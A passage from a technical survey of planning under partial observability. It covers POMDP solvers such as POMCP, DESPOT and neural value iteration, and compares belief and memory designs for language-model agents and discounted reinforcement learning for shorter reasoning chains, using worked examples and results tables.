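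QMDP assumes that the state will be fully known after the current step, so it never gives up reward to gain information. It chooses to listen only when every other action would do more harm on the current step. It works reasonably well when the agent's ordinary actions happen to reveal the state, as driving down a corridor often does.

### When a single vector is too large

PBVI's test problem in 2003, a robot chasing an opponent, had 870 states. A year later HSVI handled RockSample(7, 8), which has 7² × 2⁸ = 12,544. In RockSample(n, k), a rover moves on an n × n grid with k rocks, and its readings of whether a rock is good get noisier with distance. In the standard version it earns 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid. Each rock doubles the number of states, so RockSample(20, 20) has about 419 million.

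You and colleagues use the first of these as their small problem and the second as their largest. At eight bytes per number, one alpha vector for RockSample(20, 20) takes 3.4 GB. They report more than 14 GB, which seems too high, but even the lower figure rules out a planner that needs hundreds of vectors. Even on the much smaller RockSample(11, 11), with about 248,000 states, SARSOP needed 14 GB of memory and more than 24 hours just to load the problem.

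Neural Value Iteration treats an alpha vector as a function from states to values and trains a small neural network, less than 20 MB in size, to approximate it. It uses a point-based backup with samples in place of sums. The planner draws states from a belief, simulates each action from them, and uses the existing networks to estimate the values of the resulting states. It picks the best next node for each action and observation, then the best action, and adds a node with that action and those next nodes if no identical one exists. To train the new node's network, it simulates one step from a few thousand or more sampled states and adds γ times the next network's estimate to the reward.

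An earlier method, Monte Carlo Value Iteration (MCVI), also avoids storing vectors, but it must simulate the rest of the policy each time it needs a state's value. The number of simulator calls grows with the product of the numbers of actions, samples, nodes, repetitions and steps ahead. The network gives the same value in one evaluation.

The table shows mean discounted rewards over five runs. The planners had 1 hour for the first problem, 6 for the second and 24 for the other two. POMCGS is an offline planner that searches forward and merges similar beliefs. Recurrent PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method with memory.

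| RockSample | States | SARSOP | Neural Value Iteration | POMCGS | MCVI | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 8) | 12,544 | 21.57 | 18.95 | 20.17 | 17.34 | 7.73 |
| (11, 11) | 247,808 | 19.09 | 17.51 | 18.53 | 13.78 | 6.30 |
| (15, 15) | 7.4 million | – | 13.60 | 13.45 | 10.78 | 6.16 |
| (20, 20) | 419 million | – | 12.31 | 3.91 (out of memory) | 4.57 | 3.97 |

SARSOP is still the best choice where it fits in memory, scoring about 14% higher than Neural Value Iteration on the smallest problem and 9% higher on the next. On the largest problem, only Neural Value Iteration does much better than a rover that drives straight to the exit. With the standard rewards and γ = 0.95, that rover scores about 10 × 0.95¹⁸ = 3.97, the same as recurrent PPO, which You et al. report often settled on this behaviour. POMCGS and MCVI barely improved on it, if at all.

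Neural Value Iteration can handle continuous states directly, since a network can take any state as its input. Continuous actions and observations are harder, and You et al. had to group them into a small number of classes. On a simulated cleaning robot that locates itself with a noisy range sensor, Neural Value Iteration with nine possible actions scored 2.03, against 1.08 for POMCGS and 0.68 for MCVI.

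### Searching from the current belief

An online planner needs to find a good action only for the agent's current belief, while an offline planner has to prepare for every belief the agent might plausibly hold. The best-known online planner is POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, so it doesn't require tables for T and O.

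POMCP builds a tree whose nodes are histories of actions and observations, starting from the present. At each node it records how often it has tried each action and the average total reward that followed. It makes one decision by running thousands of simulations like this:

1. It draws a state from the current belief, which it stores as particles.
2. It moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest average plus a bonus, c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times it has tried that action there, and c is a constant. The bonus makes it return to actions it has rarely tried. The simulator supplies the next state, reward and observation, and the observation determines the next node.
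3. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it adds a node and plays on with a simple rule, such as random actions, until it reaches the depth limit.
4. It goes back up the path, multiplying by γ at each step and adding the reward, and updates the averages on the way.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem, with an even belief, γ = 0.95 and a depth limit of three, has run 100 simulations. It has tried listening 60 times with an average return of −3, the right door 20 times with an average of −42, and the left door 20 times with an average of −50. With c = 110, the scores including the exploration bonus are 27.5, 10.8 and 2.8, so the next simulation starts with listening.

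In this simulation the planner has drawn "tiger on the left". The agent listens twice, hears the tiger on the left both times, and reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. The simple rule then happens to open the right door for 10, and the depth limit ends the run. The total is 10 counting from the last step, −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 from the second listen, and −1 + 0.95 × 8.5 = 7.1 from the first. The average for listening at the root rises from −3 to −2.83.

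The simulator tracks the tiger's true location, but the planner chooses actions using averages kept for each history. About 85% of the simulations that pass through the node "listened, heard left" have the tiger on the left, so the averages at that node reflect a belief of 0.85 without an explicit belief update. QMDP, by contrast, assumes the agent sees the state after one step.

When search time runs out, the agent takes the root action with the highest average return, receives a real observation, and keeps the branch of the tree that matches both for its next decision. The particles that reached that node become the new belief. If too few reached it, the planner has to add more, as with any particle filter.

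The time POMCP takes for one simulation doesn't depend on the number of states. Silver and Veness used it on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶, both too large for any offline planner of the time to store even one vector.

### Where to stop looking

The depth limit usually comes from the discount factor. In the pseudocode that Lee and colleagues give for POMCP, a simulation ends at the first depth d where γᵈ falls below a small number ε. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, that is depth 90. Cutting the search off at depth d loses at most a fraction γᵈ of the largest possible total discounted reward. For γ = 0.95, that fraction is 36% at depth 20, 13% at depth 40 and 1.7% at depth 80.

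These are upper bounds, and the actual loss is often much smaller. In the tiger problem, with penalties of 100, the bound at depth 90 is still 20, more than the value of the optimal policy. But acting optimally after step 90 would add only about 0.01 × 19.4 ≈ 0.2.

Simulations also have a sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many simulations. With a fixed time budget, the planner can make the tree deeper only by visiting each node less often, which increases this error. Most newer online planners are designed to ease this trade-off.

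### Fixed scenarios and widening

The number of branches is the main obstacle. In the Laser Tag test problem, where a robot hunts a moving target, each reading is one of about 1.5 million combinations of distances, so two simulations that take the same action will almost never get the same reading.

DESPOT, which Adhiraj Somani, Nan Ye, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee introduced in 2013, limits the branches by fixing the randomness in advance. It draws a set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later outcome. Within a scenario, a sequence of actions always has the same result, so with K scenarios each sequence leads to at most K histories. Five actions give 125 three-step sequences, so 500 scenarios produce at most 125 × 500 = 62,500 histories at that depth, while a full Laser Tag tree would have about 4 × 10²⁰.

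A plan can overfit the sampled scenarios. With only ten scenarios in the tiger problem, there is a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that the first sound is correct in all ten. The planner would then open a door after one sound, although the true expected reward of doing so is −6.5. DESPOT uses hundreds of scenarios and subtracts a penalty for each node in the plan, so it chooses a larger plan only if the estimated value rises by more than the added penalty. Like HSVI, it uses upper and lower bounds to guide the search.

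With continuous observations, such as a distance in metres, POMCP fails because every simulation produces a new reading, so every history in the tree has exactly one particle. The planner then chooses actions as if the state were known for certain after one step, which is also QMDP's mistake. Zachary Sunberg and Mykel Kochenderfer pointed this out in 2018 and proposed the planner POMCPOW to correct it.

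POMCPOW limits the number of observations that can follow an action to about kNᵅ, where N is the number of times the planner has tried the action and k and α are constants. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, an action has 10 possible observations after 100 tries and 100 after 10,000. At the limit, the planner reuses an existing observation and adds the simulated state to that observation's node, weighted by the probability that the state would produce the observation. Each node therefore collects many weighted particles, which keeps the simulated agent properly uncertain about the state. The planner can limit continuous actions in the same way.

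### Ignoring observations that don't matter

Laouar and colleagues build the value of information into a planner called VOIMCP, which has two versions of every action. One branches on what the agent observes, and the other ignores the observation and has a single branch. VOIMCP lowers the estimated value of the first version by a fraction κ. With κ = 0.05, a branching action with an estimated value of 100 is reduced to 95, so VOIMCP prefers an action that ignores its observation and has a value of 96. Doubling the number of actions adds to the search, but the branches saved usually more than make up for it.

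Laouar and colleagues prove that, over d steps, an agent that chooses in this way loses at most a fraction κ/(1 − γ) of the largest possible total. At γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.05 this fraction is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% would require κ = 0.0005. They also prove that the planner converges to the true optimum if κ shrinks as the simulations accumulate.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They ran 1,000 trials each on Laser Tag, on tracking a target across a 10 × 10 grid, and on a RockSample variant in which every action returns noisy readings of the rocks. With budgets of 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, VOIMCP had the highest mean reward on all three, and it searched deeper than POMCP's search method. A planner that ignored every observation beat POMCP's method on the RockSample variant, and on two of the three problems it also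 beat a planner that gave a bonus to actions with unpredictable observations. With so few simulations, a planner that tries to use a huge number of noisy readings can do worse than one that ignores them.

Laouar and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may keep ignoring valuable information if a short search fails to reveal its value. The tiger problem has this structure, since one sound alone is worth nothing and only two together change the agent's last action.

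### Very long horizons

A robot that must detour to a landmark before it can find the goal may need hundreds of small movements before the detour helps. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Think Fast and Far* that most online planners do poorly beyond about 15 steps. Their planner, ROP-RAS3, searches over whole paths instead of single movements. It draws a state from the belief, picks a useful destination such as a landmark or the goal, and uses a motion planner to find a collision-free path between them. Recent motion planners use a processor's parallel instructions to find tens of thousands of such paths per second, which makes this practical during a search.

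An ordinary search compares every candidate path at every node to find the best. Liang and colleagues avoid this by changing the objective. They add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which here means choosing among the sampled paths at random. The best value then has a closed form:

V(b) = (1/η) ln E[exp(η Q(b, a))]

E is the average over paths a drawn from the reference policy, and a larger η makes the penalty weaker. With η = 0.2 and three equally likely paths worth 0, 0 and 10, V is 5.7 and the agent picks the best path 79% of the time. If the best path is worth 100, V is 94.5 and the agent picks it almost always. The planner can estimate the average from samples, so its accuracy depends on how many paths it draws, not how many exist.

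Liang and colleagues ran each planner 30 times on each problem. The table gives success rates in percent. The middle column shows a POMCP search that uses paths from the same generator. The last column shows a robot that tracks its belief and follows sampled paths without search. Ranges cover two ways of picking destinations.

| Problem | ROP-RAS3 | POMCP with the same kind of paths | Paths without search |
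|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with few landmarks, at least 100 steps | 80–90 | 0 | 43–50 |
| Four drones catching a target | 90 | 67 | 27 |
| Robot arm, goal visible only from a light | 100 | 77 | 10 |
| Robot arm among uncertain obstacles | 63–80 | 20–27 | 0 |
| Moving cans to reach one at the back of a shelf | 23–70 | 10 | 7–10 |

Thirty runs are too few to separate 80% from 90%, but most of the gaps are much larger. Ordinary POMCP, which searches over single movements, never solved the maze either. The planners had one second per decision in the navigation problems. In the shelf problem, ROP-RAS3 took about nine seconds per decision with its better rule for picking destinations, and about 2,500 movements per run.

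Some of the planner's success comes from the designer, who specifies which places are informative. On the shelf task, changing only the rule for choosing destinations and the number of simulations raised the success rate from 23% to 70%. Optimizing the modified objective also doesn't optimize the original POMDP, so a poor reference policy could limit the agent's performance. Discounting is another problem over long horizons, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,500 steps away keeps less than a millionth of its weight.

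### Replacing samples with formulas in the search

Lee and colleagues also use their mixture of particles and formulas to plan for the search-and-rescue robot. The state consists of the robot's position and heading and, for each landmark, its location, whether a victim is there, and whether the robot has already checked there. The robot can drive forward or back, turn, or scan. It observes the range and direction of nearby landmarks and gets uncertain evidence of victims.

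The robot gets its main reward for scanning a landmark with a victim it hasn't yet found. Smaller terms reward driving towards the nearest unvisited landmark that probably has a victim, and penalise effort and turning away from that landmark. The smaller terms depend on the robot's beliefs, so the designer has built some of the search strategy into the reward.

An ordinary simulation would decide at random whether a victim is present. If the probability is 0.3 and the reward is 100, each simulation gives 0 or 100, and it takes about 84 simulations to estimate the average of 30 with a standard error of 5. Lee and colleagues use the average directly. For the landmark positions, which are normally distributed, they average over a few chosen points with fixed weights.

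With this change, 100 simulations and 50 particles did about as well as 1,500 simulations of POMCPOW with 10,000 particles. A version that used the better belief but still sampled at random inside the search was only slightly better with 500 simulations than the full method with 100. Each simulation takes longer with the formulas, but the full method also did better for the same computing time.

### Taking safety out of the search

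All the planners so far express everything the designer wants as one sum of rewards. This makes it hard to choose a step length for a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area. Short steps let the robot react quickly, but a search of the same number of steps then covers less time.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, split the work among three controllers. The first steers the robot toward the goal as if its average estimated position were correct. The second gathers information by changing the first controller's command just enough to reduce an estimate of how far the robot is from knowing its position. A function trained by reinforcement learning in simulation produces that estimate. The third is a safety filter that runs faster than the others and changes the command as little as possible to keep nearly all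 the particles out of the forbidden area.

In one test, a robot starts between −10 and 10 on a line and has to reach the middle without passing 10. Its sensor is most accurate at the edge of the forbidden area. The table gives the share of 100 runs that reached the goal, stayed safe, or did both. The two tree-search planners are POMCPOW and a related method, each modified to also limit an expected penalty for danger.

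| Planner | Reached goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree search, long steps | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| First tree search, steps a tenth as long | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second tree search, long steps | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Second tree search, steps a tenth as long | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Goal controller alone | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Goal and information controllers, no filter | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
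| All three controllers | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In a two-dimensional version where the robot senses only its distance to an antenna, the full system succeeded in 95% of runs and the tree searches in none. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because the tree searches had a different objective, which was to maximise closeness to the goal subject to a limit on average danger. Under that objective, a robot that has to move away from the goal to find out where it is loses reward at first.

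The guaranteed probability of safety is lower than the rate observed in tests. The guarantee covers the interval between two measurements, so the guarantee for a whole run is the product of those for its intervals. In a third test, where the robot finds its position by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues set the guarantee to 90% per interval because the robot wouldn't move otherwise. Over a ten-second run with five measurements a second, that guarantees only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in about 97% of runs at most settings that made it find its position early. Guaranteeing 99% over the whole run would require 99.98% per interval, which takes about 5,000 particles.

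When the robot could delay finding its position, its average path fell from 7.5 metres to 4.2, but the share of safe runs also fell, from 97% to 88%. The controllers can also block one another. In one simulation the robot stood still because the goal controller's command would have taken part of the belief through the forbidden area. It started moving again by switching to the most informative direction after a second without progress. On a real platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness, the information controller ran 10 times a second and the filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles.

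### Modelling a real task by hand

Finding an object in a cluttered room shows how much a designer has to specify. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *POMDP-based object search with growing state space and hybrid action domain*, start with a robot that has a map of the furniture and photographs of the target but doesn't know what is on the tables. Their model has the following parts:

- The state holds the robot's position, the height of its body and the angles of its head, plus a record for every object. The record gives the object's position, size, whether the robot can move it, whether the robot has classified it, and how strongly each of eight parts of it resembles the target.
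- The robot can move itself or its camera, declare an object to be the target or an obstacle, or remove an object.
- An observation lists the objects in view, with noisy evidence for or against a match on the four nearest parts of each.
- The largest reward is for removing the target. Correct declarations earn less, every action has a small penalty, removal has twice that penalty, and impossible actions such as driving into a table have a large one.

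The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward 20 actions away keeps 12% of its value. This discounting is tolerable because each action is a whole manoeuvre.

If the robot sees no objects when it starts, the model gives it no reason to look at one table before another. Chen and colleagues add an imaginary target whose possible positions cover all the work surfaces. When the camera sees an empty patch of table, the probability that the target is there falls, and the search moves on to places where it could still be.

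The state also grows as the robot finds new objects, which would normally force the planner to throw away its search tree. Chen and colleagues store the simulated histories and add the new object to each one, so the planner can reuse most of its earlier work. Before the search begins, a neural network removes camera positions that are unlikely to show anything useful.

In simulations with two kinds of robot, the planner found targets faster and more reliably than other POMDP planners and than search methods built on large language models, given the same computing time and vision system. Chen and colleagues also ran it in real offices. Some of the test scenes deliberately had objects in odd places, where methods that rely on common sense about where things belong do badly. The model assumes that every action succeeds, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve even in simulation.

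Maintenance planning, which Bhustali and colleagues also treat as a POMDP, is simpler to specify. The hidden state is how worn each component is, the observations are inspection results, and the rewards are the negative costs of inspections, repairs and failures. A common rule is to inspect at fixed intervals and repair anything worn beyond a set level. A belief-based policy can instead skip an inspection when no likely result would change the next repair. Such problems are difficult because the number of states grows quickly. Ten components with four levels of wear each have about a million joint states, four times as many as the RockSample problem that took SARSOP more than a day to load.

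## Agents that must learn the model or the memory

An exact planner needs T, O and R, and an online planner such as POMCP needs a simulator that follows them. An agent in an unfamiliar building or computer system usually starts with neither. Kaelbling and colleagues left open how an agent might acquire a model. Later researchers have had agents learn a model from experience and then plan with it, plan against several candidate models at once, or learn from reward what to remember, without a model.

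### Several candidate models at once

If the designer has a short list of possible models, the simplest approach is to treat the correct model as part of the hidden state. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and model, and revises these probabilities with the usual belief update. Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive POMDP.

In the tiger problem, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its hearing is 85% accurate and that it is useless. After ten sounds from each side, it puts the odds at about 840 to 1 that its hearing is useless, so it stops relying on the sounds. Maintaining a belief over both the state and the model is practical when there are few candidate models. *Belief-State Engine* notes that with infinitely many candidates the exact update becomes intractable, except for families of models where the update has a convenient formula.

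This approach needs a starting probability for each model. If experts disagree, as they do about the endangered bird in Bovy and colleagues' example, the designer may have no basis for choosing one. Bovy and colleagues therefore maximise the expected reward under whichever model is worst for the agent. They imagine an opponent who chooses the starting belief, which a linear program finds as the point where the upper surface of the alpha vectors is lowest. A second linear program gives the agent's best reply, a set of probabilities for choosing among policy trees at the start.

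An agent that wants the best worst-case value across several possible models may have to act at random. Suppose two experts disagree about which of two measures would save a threatened bird species, and there is time for only one. Each measure has value 1 in the model of the expert who favors it and 0 in the other's. Committing to either measure therefore has a worst case of 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin flip has an expected value of 1/2 in both models.

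The extra computation grows quickly with the number of models. On a 3 × 3 RockSample grid with one good rock among two, three or four, Bovy and colleagues' planner took 2, 18 and 65 times as long as solving the candidate models one by one. The policy's worst case was close to the reward of an agent that knew the right model, and far better than the worst case of planning for the wrong model. The experts need to use the same reward scale, or the policy will favour whichever model has the largest reward values.

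Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, use a version with an adjustable degree of caution, α. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times a weighted average of the expected future value under the worst candidate model, with weight α, and the best, with weight 1 − α. The recursion picks the worst and best models again at every step, so a cautious agent prepares for rules that could change between steps. Its belief covers only the state, so it doesn't learn which model fits its observations. Bovy and colleagues keep the model fixed for the whole run, which is less pessimistic when the world follows one set of rules.

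### Writing the model from experience

Without a list of candidate models, the agent has to build a model from its past actions and observations. Older methods usually need a large amount of experience. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount by having a large language model write the POMDP as code.

The Pinductor system gives a language model a description of the task, ten recorded runs, and a format for writing down states, such as a grid with the agent's position and direction. The runs contain actions, observations and rewards but not the hidden states. The language model then writes programs for the starting state, the transitions T, the observations O and the rewards R.

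Since nobody has recorded the true states, Pinductor scores a proposed model by how well it explains the observations:

1. It draws particles from the proposed starting distribution and moves them through the proposed T, using the recorded actions.
2. For each particle, it runs the proposed observation program and measures the distance d between the predicted and the recorded observation. The particle gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/κ), where κ is a small constant.
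3. It resamples the particles by weight and continues to the next step. The model's score is the average logarithm of the weights under the resulting beliefs, added up over the run.
4. It sends the language model the code, the score, the worst mismatches and the situations in which earlier versions of T disagree, and asks for a revision.

The second step tolerates some mismatch between predicted and recorded observations because the language model's observation programs are usually deterministic. Under an exact update, a single wrong square in a predicted picture would give the recorded observation zero probability and eliminate the particle.

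Once it has a good model, the agent plans with it, plays three live episodes and revises the model after each. Six and colleagues compared this agent with POMDP Coder, a similar system that sees the true states after each run. The two earned about the same reward on five small grid worlds. On an easy version of Minesweeper they scored 0.68 and 0.72, and both won 67% of games. The language model's general knowledge was not enough by itself. When the agent wrote the model once and didn't revise it, it won 8% of episodes in one grid world and 5% in another, compared with 83% and 80% for the full system.

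Pinductor did worse on a task with stacked blocks, where the agent sees only the stack in front of it. It won 60% of episodes, while POMDP Coder won all of them and the same planner won 97% with the true model. Six and colleagues trace part of the shortfall to what the gripper does at the end of the row. The recorded runs leave this unclear, and live play did not reliably correct the model's assumption about it. The language model's answers also varied a lot. Given the same request 50 times, it wrote an exactly correct model of the task 36% of the time. On harder versions of Minesweeper, planning failed even with the true model, so better learning would not have helped without better planning.

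Agents that learn their memory directly from reward need much more experience. PPO-GRU, a standard method of this kind, uses a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. Training adjusts both what the network stores and how it acts, but does not require the stored numbers to represent a belief. After 1,000 live episodes, PPO-GRU scored below Pinductor on every task except one grid world. DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of the world, came close to Pinductor on most tasks when it started from the same ten recordings, but it also needed 1,000 episodes.

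### When the history is a transcript

Agents built on language models face the same problem when they browse the web or repair software. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) models such tasks as a POMDP. The hidden state is the task environment, such as the files on a computer or the contents of a website. The actions are tool calls, and the observations are the text that the tools return. The reward usually comes only at the end, if the task succeeds, and the agent has a limited number of steps. The history is the transcript of the agent's actions and observations. Most such agents put the whole transcript into the language model's input at every step.

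The transcript contains all the evidence, since the belief can be computed from the history. But the language model has to work out afresh at each step what that evidence implies, and may do so badly. *Belief-State Engine* also points out that two transcripts can imply the same belief and still lead to different actions. In the tiger problem, for example, a language model may respond differently to "left, right, left" and to a single "left". The transcript also grows with every step, so each decision takes more computation, and an agent that runs out of space has to drop or summarise older entries. One advantage of the transcript over a belief is that it preserves evidence that the agent's model is wrong.

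Training can make the language model better at reading histories. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on runs that followed an optimal policy, then gave it a few example runs from a new task and let it act. This roughly halved its shortfall from the optimum on long tasks with visible states and also produced large gains when the state was hidden. The method needs an optimal or nearly optimal planner to produce the training runs, so it is useful mainly where someone can already solve similar problems.

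### An exact belief outside the language model

In *Belief-State Engine*, a small program outside the language model does the Bayesian update. At each step it gives the model a list of the possible states with their probabilities and a fixed description of the task. The model never receives the transcript. The designer still has to supply T and O.

In the tiger experiment described earlier, each agent heard one sound before its first decision. The two agents without probabilities opened a door at once. The agent with the exact belief listened another 1.45 times on average, chose the right door in 38 of 40 episodes and had a mean return of +3.06, compared with −12 for the others. It behaved much like an agent that listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other.

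The tiger problem suits the design, though. The prompt tells the language model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. As with QMDP, the agent listens only because the other immediate options are worse, and the rule would fail if the agent could wait without a penalty.

The result was also unstable. A second run with the same prompt and settings got only 21 of 25 episodes right, with a mean return of −9.23. The average return over all 65 episodes is about −1.7, much better than −12. In a second task, the agents scanned and attacked a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure. The average return was −2.8 for the agent with exact probabilities, 7.9 for one that kept written notes, and −5.4 for one that saw only the latest observation. With 40 episodes each, these differences are well within the noise.

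The paper's main argument is that a belief is better than a transcript, but its experiments don't test this. They omit QMDP, POMCP and an agent that reads its full transcript, all of which were planned but not run for lack of budget. The results therefore show that exact probabilities can help an agent that would otherwise have almost no memory.

### Memories written in text

Most tasks for language-model agents have no list of states and no known T or O, so exact probabilities aren't available. PABU, a system by Jiang and colleagues, keeps a short written memory instead. The memory contains the user's request, the stage the task has reached, the actions the agent has tried during that stage, the actions now available and any earlier observations it has saved. For example, while an agent asked to heat some milk is still looking for the milk, the memory lists the cupboards it has opened. At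 each step the language model decides whether to save the last observation, writes down the current stage and picks an action. The memory holds one best guess of the state, and Jiang and colleagues say it is not a probabilistic estimate.

The system was trained on recorded successful runs, after a language model had labelled which actions were essential, which stage each belonged to and which observations mattered later. On AgentGym, a set of eight text environments, it completed 81.0% of tasks in 9.5 steps on average. The best earlier system trained on the same recordings completed 65.4%, and another completed 60.8% and took 13.0 steps.

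Most of the improvement seems to come from the training labels, not the memory. On household tasks, a small model trained on full histories succeeded 48.5% of the time. Removing unhelpful actions from the training data raised this to 80.5%, and replacing them with the next essential action raised it to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to the short memory raised it to 90.0%. The short memory's clearer benefit was halving the text the model had to read.

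*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) represents some of the agent's uncertainty in text. One language model maintains a list of claims, such as where an object is or which rooms connect, and gives each claim one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model uses this list, the goal and the latest observation to choose actions. Both models learn by reinforcement learning and are rewarded for completing the task. The first model also earns reward when a third language model judges that its claims are consistent and match the environment.

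Singh and colleagues trained the agent on one kind of text adventure and tested it on three. The table gives average success rates in percent for two sizes of base model.

| Agent | 3 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE, seven labels | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Claims trained on task success alone | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Claim-writing model left untrained | 51.3 | 56.7 |
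| Untrained summary with no labels | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| PABU | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Full transcript, trained on reward | 58.3 | 74.0 |

Singh and colleagues emphasise that success drops by about 34 points when a plain summary replaces the labelled claims. But the model that wrote the summaries was untrained, so the fairer comparison is with the untrained claim-writer, which gives a drop of about 12 points. With trained models, going from seven labels to two lowers success by 4.5 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. Degrees of certainty therefore seem to help, but by less than 34 points.

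The third row is a direct test of learning a memory from reward alone. Without the additional rewards for accurate claims, the smaller model lost almost no points, while the larger one lost 18.5. Two models are too few to explain the difference.

The labels are also less accurate than Singh and colleagues suggest. They convert each label to a probability and compute the Brier score, the average squared error of these probabilities, which falls from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. They describe the final score as well below the 0.25 that a constant guess of 50% would earn, but it is higher, and lower scores are better. Part of the error may come from the conversion, which treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, so every true claim with that label gets the maximum error. On cooking tasks, the larger model succeeded 69.0% of the time with labelled claims and 75.5% with the full transcript instead.

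The four designs differ in what they store and in what somebody has to supply beforehand.

| Design | What the agent stores | Form of the belief | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief-State Engine* | a probability for every state | full distribution | complete T and O |
| Pinductor | a set of sampled states | approximate distribution | a format for states, recorded runs and a measure of distance between observations |
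| Agent-BRACE | claims with seven labels | degree of certainty for each claim | categories of claim and a judge that checks them against the environment |
| PABU | current stage, attempted actions, saved observations | one best guess | successful runs with labels |

Agent-BRACE's claims don't define a distribution over states because each label applies to only one claim. Like a factored belief, the claims can't express that a key must be in exactly one of two rooms.

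The best evidence that uncertainty matters comes from the tiger problem and the text adventures, where an agent often has to choose between looking further and acting. Uncertainty probably matters less in PABU's household tasks, because opening a cupboard shows exactly what is in it, and the agent mostly needs to remember where it has looked. No paper tests all four designs on the same task. Only PABU and Agent-BRACE were compared directly, and PABU scored 1.2 points higher than the full-transcript agent with the smaller model and 11.3 points lower with the larger one.

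### Discounting long answers

Reasoning language models also write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and training them with reinforcement learning often makes these chains longer. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues shorten the chains by discounting the reward for a correct answer (*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

A language model answering a question can be treated as an agent in a finite-horizon MDP. The state is the text so far, which the model can see in full, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). When the model stops, a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without a discount, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, so the reward does not favor shorter answers. With a discount factor γ, a correct answer of n tokens is worth about γⁿ.

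Suppose a model can follow one of three policies. Policy A is always right and uses 300 tokens. Policy B is always right and uses 400. Policy C is right 90% of the time and uses 200.

| γ | A: 300 tokens, 100% right | B: 400 tokens, 100% right | C: 200 tokens, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.670 | 0.737 |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.121 |

A and B tie when γ = 1, and any discount makes A better than B. If γ is below about 0.99895, the model does better with C, even though C is somewhat less accurate.

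Ayoub and colleagues prove that the threshold described earlier for MDPs, the Blackwell discount factor, also exists when the model is limited to a finite set of policies. The argument goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. With a finite horizon, the value of each policy is a polynomial in γ. Two different polynomials cross only finitely many times, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1, and the same policies are best everywhere between that point and 1. Because polynomials are continuous, these policies are also best at γ = 1, so they have the highest possible accuracy.

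To see why it is also the shortest such policy, let p be a policy's accuracy and L the average length of its correct answers. For γ close to 1, its value is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, differences in accuracy outweigh differences in length, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that, up to a point, brevity and accuracy don't conflict.

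The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because exact ties in accuracy are rare. If one policy is right 90.1% of the time with 400 tokens and another 90.0% with 200, the more accurate policy is optimal only when γ is above about 0.999994. At any practical discount the shorter policy is optimal, and most users would happily accept losing a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues don't know the threshold in advance, so they lower γ as far as they can without reducing accuracy on the training questions.

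In training, they discount only the reward for a correct answer, and only reasoning tokens count toward the discount. When they discounted over the entire response, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalize moving too far from a recent version of the model, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

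Some of the results are below. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, MATH is harder, and AMC 2023 and OLYMPIAD come from competitions.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
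| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Across all 12 combinations of model and test, answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and the largest fall in accuracy was 1.2 points. Much of the ten-point gain on AMC 2023 is probably due to chance, because the test has only a few dozen questions. In separate runs with different discounts, answers became shorter and accuracy fell once γ was too small, as expected.

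## Agents that must defer to people: hidden goals and limited horizons

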